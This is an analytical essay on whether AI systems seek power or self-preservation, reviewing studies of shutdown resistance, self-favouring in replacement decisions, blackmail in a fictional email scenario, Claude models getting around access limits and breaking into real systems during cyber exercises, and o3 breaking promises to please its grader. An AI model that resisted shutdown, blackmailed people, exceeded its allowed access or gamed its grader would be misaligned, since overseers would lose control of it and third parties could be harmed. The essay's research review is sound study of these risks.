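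A system counts as planning agentically if it does something close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour on that basis. It does not need an explicit internal objective function, and its objectives can be complicated and change with its circumstances. Carlsmith also points out that all complex thinking is made up of many simpler steps, so a system can be made of heuristics and still plan. The planning can also be spread over several systems. In a company, one AI could propose plans, another predict their effect on earnings, and a third judge whether they were legal. Together they would plan to increase earnings lawfully, though none of them individually would be trying to do so.

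A system like this could still pursue a harmful aim without seeking power if it never considered plans that involve power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when it should also supply town B. It might plan skilfully for town A and never think of taking over more computers. Training might well produce this limitation, since developers would penalize any power-seeking they noticed. But the AI would have to consistently ignore options that are useful according to its own model of the world, which Carlsmith thinks would be delicate to achieve.

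In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches a purely behavioural version of the argument. Like other behavioural versions, it needs a reason to expect the system to keep bringing about the same outcome in new circumstances. He thinks the case is weaker if training selected against visible power-seeking, and he finds the argument strongest when it relies on something like agentic planning.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that planning must drive the system's behaviour, since a language model may be able to plan without acting on a plan. The system must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, it may not have time to benefit from hacking into other computers. Finally, seeking power must seem better to it than its best alternative, given the risk of failure and any reluctance to do what seeking power requires. He thinks existing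 AI agents meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation, but he is much less sure about this last one.

### Amodei's objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) is sceptical of the usual argument that AI will learn to seek power because power helps with so many training tasks.

Amodei objects that this wrongly assumes AI models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He writes that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they first train on. Later training mostly selects among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model doesn't have to work that out from the goal.

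He still thinks AI could be dangerous, because models develop many strange behaviours and he expects some of these to be both persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, or decide that it is playing a video game it can win only by exterminating humanity. It might even seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without any further aim.

Readers of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, disagreed about whether Amodei had attacked a straw man. Amodei's point about single-mindedness doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument, which allows a system to have many changing objectives. His point about teaching a model how to work is more relevant, because it suggests how training could produce an AI that never considers seizing power.

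One critic replied that an AI with no tendency to seek power wouldn't be powerful enough to do what people want from it, and that even if it were, someone else could easily build a stronger AI that did seek power. The second claim is about competition between developers, so it doesn't show that any particular capable system will seek power.

Another participant answered the first claim with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still only write the program, because training would have shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code gets written. The participant acknowledged that people sometimes have to reason about consequences, as they did to reach the Moon, but said that experts in established fields often recognise the right move immediately. The critic thought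 that fiercely competitive fields were a better guide to how powerful AI would behave.

### Agents that work for a day

In his essay, Amodei cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person about four hours. By late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Longer tasks usually involve more obstacles. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting past each obstacle, it has a 60% chance of getting past 10 in a row, but only an 8% chance of getting past 50. To get past 50 half the time, it needs a success rate of 98.6% on each. So an agent that finishes long tasks must be very good at overcoming obstacles, but it could do this by searching for solutions or by knowing many standard fixes.

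Suppose such an agent loses access to the server where it tests its code. If search drives its behaviour, we should expect it to look for any other way to run the tests, including ways that nobody taught it or allowed. If it relies on learned methods, we should expect it to do what programmers usually do, such as check the settings or ask for access, and to be more likely to get stuck when no familiar method works. When it misbehaves, it should tend to repeat shortcuts that training rewarded or behaviour it picked up from human writing.

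Success-conditioned convergence implies little about most of these tasks, because most ways of fixing a bug harm nobody. But some tasks have a small alignment tax. For example, breaking into a locked server might raise the agent's chance of finishing from 60% to 90%. Training that rewards only finished work would then favour breaking in, whether the agent plans the break-in or learns it as a habit. This would be a small-scale version of Turner's weaker conjecture, and it doesn't require a represented goal.

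In the discussion of Turner's 2024 memo, someone asked him about training an AI for a very long time in rich environments, with rewards based on results. He agreed that this could be a very bad idea and might well produce broad agency, but it wasn't obvious to him that it would lead to disaster by default.

The best way to distinguish search from learned methods would be to set a task that requires an unfamiliar step. Such steps are hard to find for language models, because people have written so much about hacking, escaping and resisting shutdown. When a model does one of these things, it may have found through search that this would help with its task, or it may be reproducing a pattern from its training text.

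## What do language models do when their survival or resources are at stake?

A language model that resists shutdown may have a goal that it can't reach while it is off. It may also have learned in training to keep working on whatever task it is given, be imitating stories about rebellious machines, or have misunderstood its instructions. All four explanations can produce the same behaviour, so the most useful experiments change something that should affect the behaviour under only one of them.

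### Answers that look like power-seeking

If training for results pushes models towards generally useful steps such as avoiding shutdown, we might expect this tendency to grow during reinforcement learning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, with rewards from a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

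The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 items from InstrumentalEval, a set of written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people and pretending to be aligned. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

| Point in training | Instrumental answers | Share of the 76 items |
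|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate rose early on, then fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger version of the model, it was 35.5% after the example answers and 22.4% at the end, but the researchers didn't test that version in between.

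So more reinforcement learning doesn't always mean more of this behaviour. But Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct maths or code creates little direct incentive for a model to gather resources or protect itself. They also suggest that late training may have made the model less likely to express such reasoning without removing whatever produces it.

The scores are not very reliable either. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and the published figures suggest that it found almost no instrumental behaviour. The judges agreed on 67 answers for the final model and 57 after the example answers, which in both cases is the number GPT-4o had judged non-instrumental. The average gap between their scores at both points also equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had scored everything close to zero. The rise and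 fall may therefore depend on what GPT-4o counts as instrumental behaviour.

Some of the items also prompt the answers they test for. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it must say how it would handle them, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. A model could describe something underhand because it is answering the question, or because its training text contains many scheming machines. Alparslan and colleagues accept that a high score does not establish that a model has a corresponding internal goal, or that it would behave the same way elsewhere.

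### Arguing both sides of a replacement

We can learn more by changing whose survival is at stake and keeping everything else the same. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace its AI system with a new one. They showed each model the same test results twice, telling it first that it was the system in use and then that it was the candidate. The candidate always had the better average, by up to five percentage points.

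A model that rejects a two-point improvement as not worth the trouble in one role should also reject it in the other. The researchers counted how often a model instead chose to keep the old system when playing the old system and to install the new one when playing the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning, 61.3% for GPT-5.2, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

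Random answers would produce a rate of 25%, but they would also make models vote against themselves both times just as often, which the researchers report was extremely rare. Models favoured themselves most when the two systems were less than two points apart. When playing the old system, they often brought up switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, and when playing the new one they dismissed those costs.

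This behavior seems different from that of Omohundro's chess robot, which wants to stay on so that it can win games. The candidate would do the company's work better, so an agent that cared only about that work would usually have no reason to resist being replaced. The results fit a model that values its own operation, but they also fit a model that is playing a role. People whose jobs are under threat tend to argue for keeping them, and salespeople tend to argue for switching to their new product. A model that imitates human text well might likewise argue for whichever side it is on.

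Migliarini and colleagues included a neutral role, in which the model compared two systems as an outsider. The model made mostly the same choices as the candidate and as the outsider, so the inconsistency came mainly from its choices as the system in use. But because the outsider had no side to argue for, a better test of the role-playing explanation would make the model a spokesperson for some other system. If it defended that system as strongly as it defended itself, we would have little reason to explain its behavior as self-preservation.

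The effect of reasoning also counts against the idea that models protect themselves because they have worked out that survival serves their goals. If they had, they should protect themselves at least as reliably when they have longer to think. Instead, the self-preservation rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot, and the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 85.6% to 41.6% with reasoning switched on. This suggests that the behavior comes from a quick association that reasoning partly corrects. However, models that reason more are also more likely to notice that they are in a test and give the answer they think the testers want.

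When the researchers told a version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning to accept replacement, its rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%. They take the remainder as a sign of a robust objective that competes with the instruction, but a strong habit of arguing for the side the model was assigned would have the same effect.

A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement. In a version with real model names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with worse results. Migliarini and colleagues say they measured choices, not the motives behind them.

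### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether models would let themselves be shut down before finishing a job. A model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still managed to keep answering problems.

According to Thorstad, the three most capable of the 13 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate dropped to 2% once the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad adds that the researchers studied a single task in which nobody could come to much harm, and that most of the models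 rarely resisted.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines whether the models were simply unsure what to do, since the same user had told them to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they couldn't do both. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately.

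| Situation | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear rule that shutdown comes before the task | 100% |
| The same rule, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, as a conscientious employee might, so the 7% doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. The clear rule also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with no resistance in 500 runs. Zero cases in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

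The last row resembles the delivery robot with no parcels left. After the answers were submitted, staying on no longer helped with the task, and all three models shut down every time. A model with a strong wish to stay on for its own sake, or a general habit of resisting shutdown, should have resisted there too. A drive to finish the task explains the results much better. Google DeepMind found that whenever Gemini failed to comply with the advance instruction, its written reasoning mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. In many of those runs, the reasoning also included speculation that getting past the shutdown might be the real puzzle.

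One result could be evidence that models value survival itself. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that Palisade's models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again. But they may have resisted because never running again would also mean never finishing the task. Google DeepMind's models didn't resist even when they were about to be wiped, although they also had clearer instructions. Google DeepMind's researchers don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but they think the test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

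A commenter on their post thought they had missed the point. The models had apparently worked out that shutdown would stop them from finishing, as instrumental convergence predicts, but then gave more weight to an explicit instruction. Another participant replied that this was only a narrow form of convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because of the task it has just received. A general form, in which training makes a model preserve itself whenever it can, would be much more worrying, and the experiment gave no evidence for it. If people can set a model's goals through instructions, they can also instruct it to put shutdown first.

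The commenter answered that a model could work out from scratch in every session that staying on is useful, and that this would be about as dangerous. Whether that is true depends on how well overriding instructions work in situations their writers didn't foresee. But the exchange shows that a model may not need a lasting goal of its own for the argument to apply. The user's request works rather like the corridor robot's memory slot, because changing it redirects the model. The model has a reason to stay on while it works on the request, and that reason disappears when the task ends.

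### Stories about machines that want to live

A push to finish tasks doesn't explain every case. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, 16 models each managed a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut them down. Many tried to blackmail him. Most still did so when the researchers gave them no goal and said that the replacement had the same priorities. The researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

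Anthropic later offered another explanation for the blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company came to believe that the behavior originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The scenario does resemble the start of a thriller, and if a model was trained on hundreds of stories in which the machine fights back, blackmail may simply be a likely continuation.

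Chin reports that the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. This gives some support to the idea that the model had been imitating a character, because if stories can reduce the behaviour, other stories could plausibly have caused it. But the new training might also have changed the model's goals, so we can't tell from the drop whether the model had been imitating a character or pursuing a goal.

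Imitation could also explain why models protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. This behaviour is hard to explain by a model's need to keep running to complete its own task. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying how people protect those they empathise with, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

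A model that only imitates a character who wants to survive can still be harmful, because it may take the same steps as a model that wants to survive, for as long as it stays in character. Its behaviour would probably be less consistent, however, because it would depend on whether the situation resembles a story.

### Working around restrictions on real websites

All these experiments used invented situations, but some evidence comes from models acting on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that a website had restricted, and getting around limits on their own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

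Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so we can't tell how often models work around a restriction instead of stopping at it. The cases show what models can do when an obstacle keeps them from finishing a task.

A learned rule such as "if one way fails, try another" would explain much of this. Training rewards finished work, and users want the model to get past most obstacles in a programming task, such as a missing file or a broken link. A model could then treat a fee or an access limit the same way. The sensitive form was a police department's tip page, where Claude submitted invented information. A model in the habit of filling in forms could do that without predicting what would happen next.

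The more serious incidents are harder to explain this way. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

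In one run, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account and looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it treated as a requirement for registration. When this failed, it found another way to get an account. This is resource acquisition as Bostrom described it, on a small scale. The money was for a particular step, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, or of attempts to evade oversight, in any of the incidents. A model with an intrinsic tendency to seek power might have kept collecting money or access after they stopped being useful for the exercise.

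A tendency to complete tasks is therefore enough to explain why the model kept going, but not how it got past one obstacle after another. To do that, it had to either search for solutions or already know a very large number of methods. The exercise supplied the goal, so the model didn't need to have one beforehand.

Anthropic also reran the models from points partway through these incidents, after editing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

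Unclear instructions therefore explain part of what Opus 4.7 did. Mythos 5 seems to have behaved more like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. But a planner that cared a lot about the exercise and very little about harm would also have continued. Anthropic calls this recklessness, and found that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever justified continuing.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

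Ideally, we would distinguish a habit from an aim by changing only what the model believes about the aim. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They looked for the aim of getting approval from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work in training, rather than the aim of survival.

A model is called reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. High scores don't show that a model is reward-seeking because, as Turner argued, a model can earn them without any concept of reward. A model that does what its developers want will also behave the same as one that seeks the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

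The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a model might not believe what it read in a prompt, or might suspect a test.

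The documents had to give the two sides opposite preferences. In earlier trials, they described only one party's preferences, and models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing. A model that did what the grader liked might therefore have been trying to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, without any safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete a programming task. It broke the promise this often:

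| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing raised the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points in the early version and by 78 in the late one. This roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one.

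The researchers found a similar trend for matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users and leadership. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, so it hadn't just become more responsive to whatever it read. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

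Neither a fixed habit of finishing tasks nor unclear instructions can explain the late version's results, because both copies had the same task and instructions, yet one of them usually kept its promise. Changing the model's belief about what the grader wanted changed its behaviour, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that a goal is represented. Højmark and colleagues also cite interpretability work on Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. This changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

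The evidence comes only from programming tasks and, for o3, only from versions that the company hadn't given safety training. The method also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim. Some models recognised similar tests and sided with users because they predicted that graders would reward it.

An aim such as winning approval does not always lead to power-seeking. A model that wants approval has a reason to shut down if it believes the grader rewards shutting down. But its good behaviour would then depend on that belief, so even if it complied 100% of the time in a test, we would know little about what it would do if it thought no grader was watching.

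Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other tendencies too. To test shutdown resistance, one copy of a model could learn that another system always finishes a switched-off model's work, and the other copy could learn that the work is lost. A model that resists shutdown to get its work done should resist much more if it believes the work would be lost, while one that values staying on, or resists out of habit, should resist about equally in both cases.
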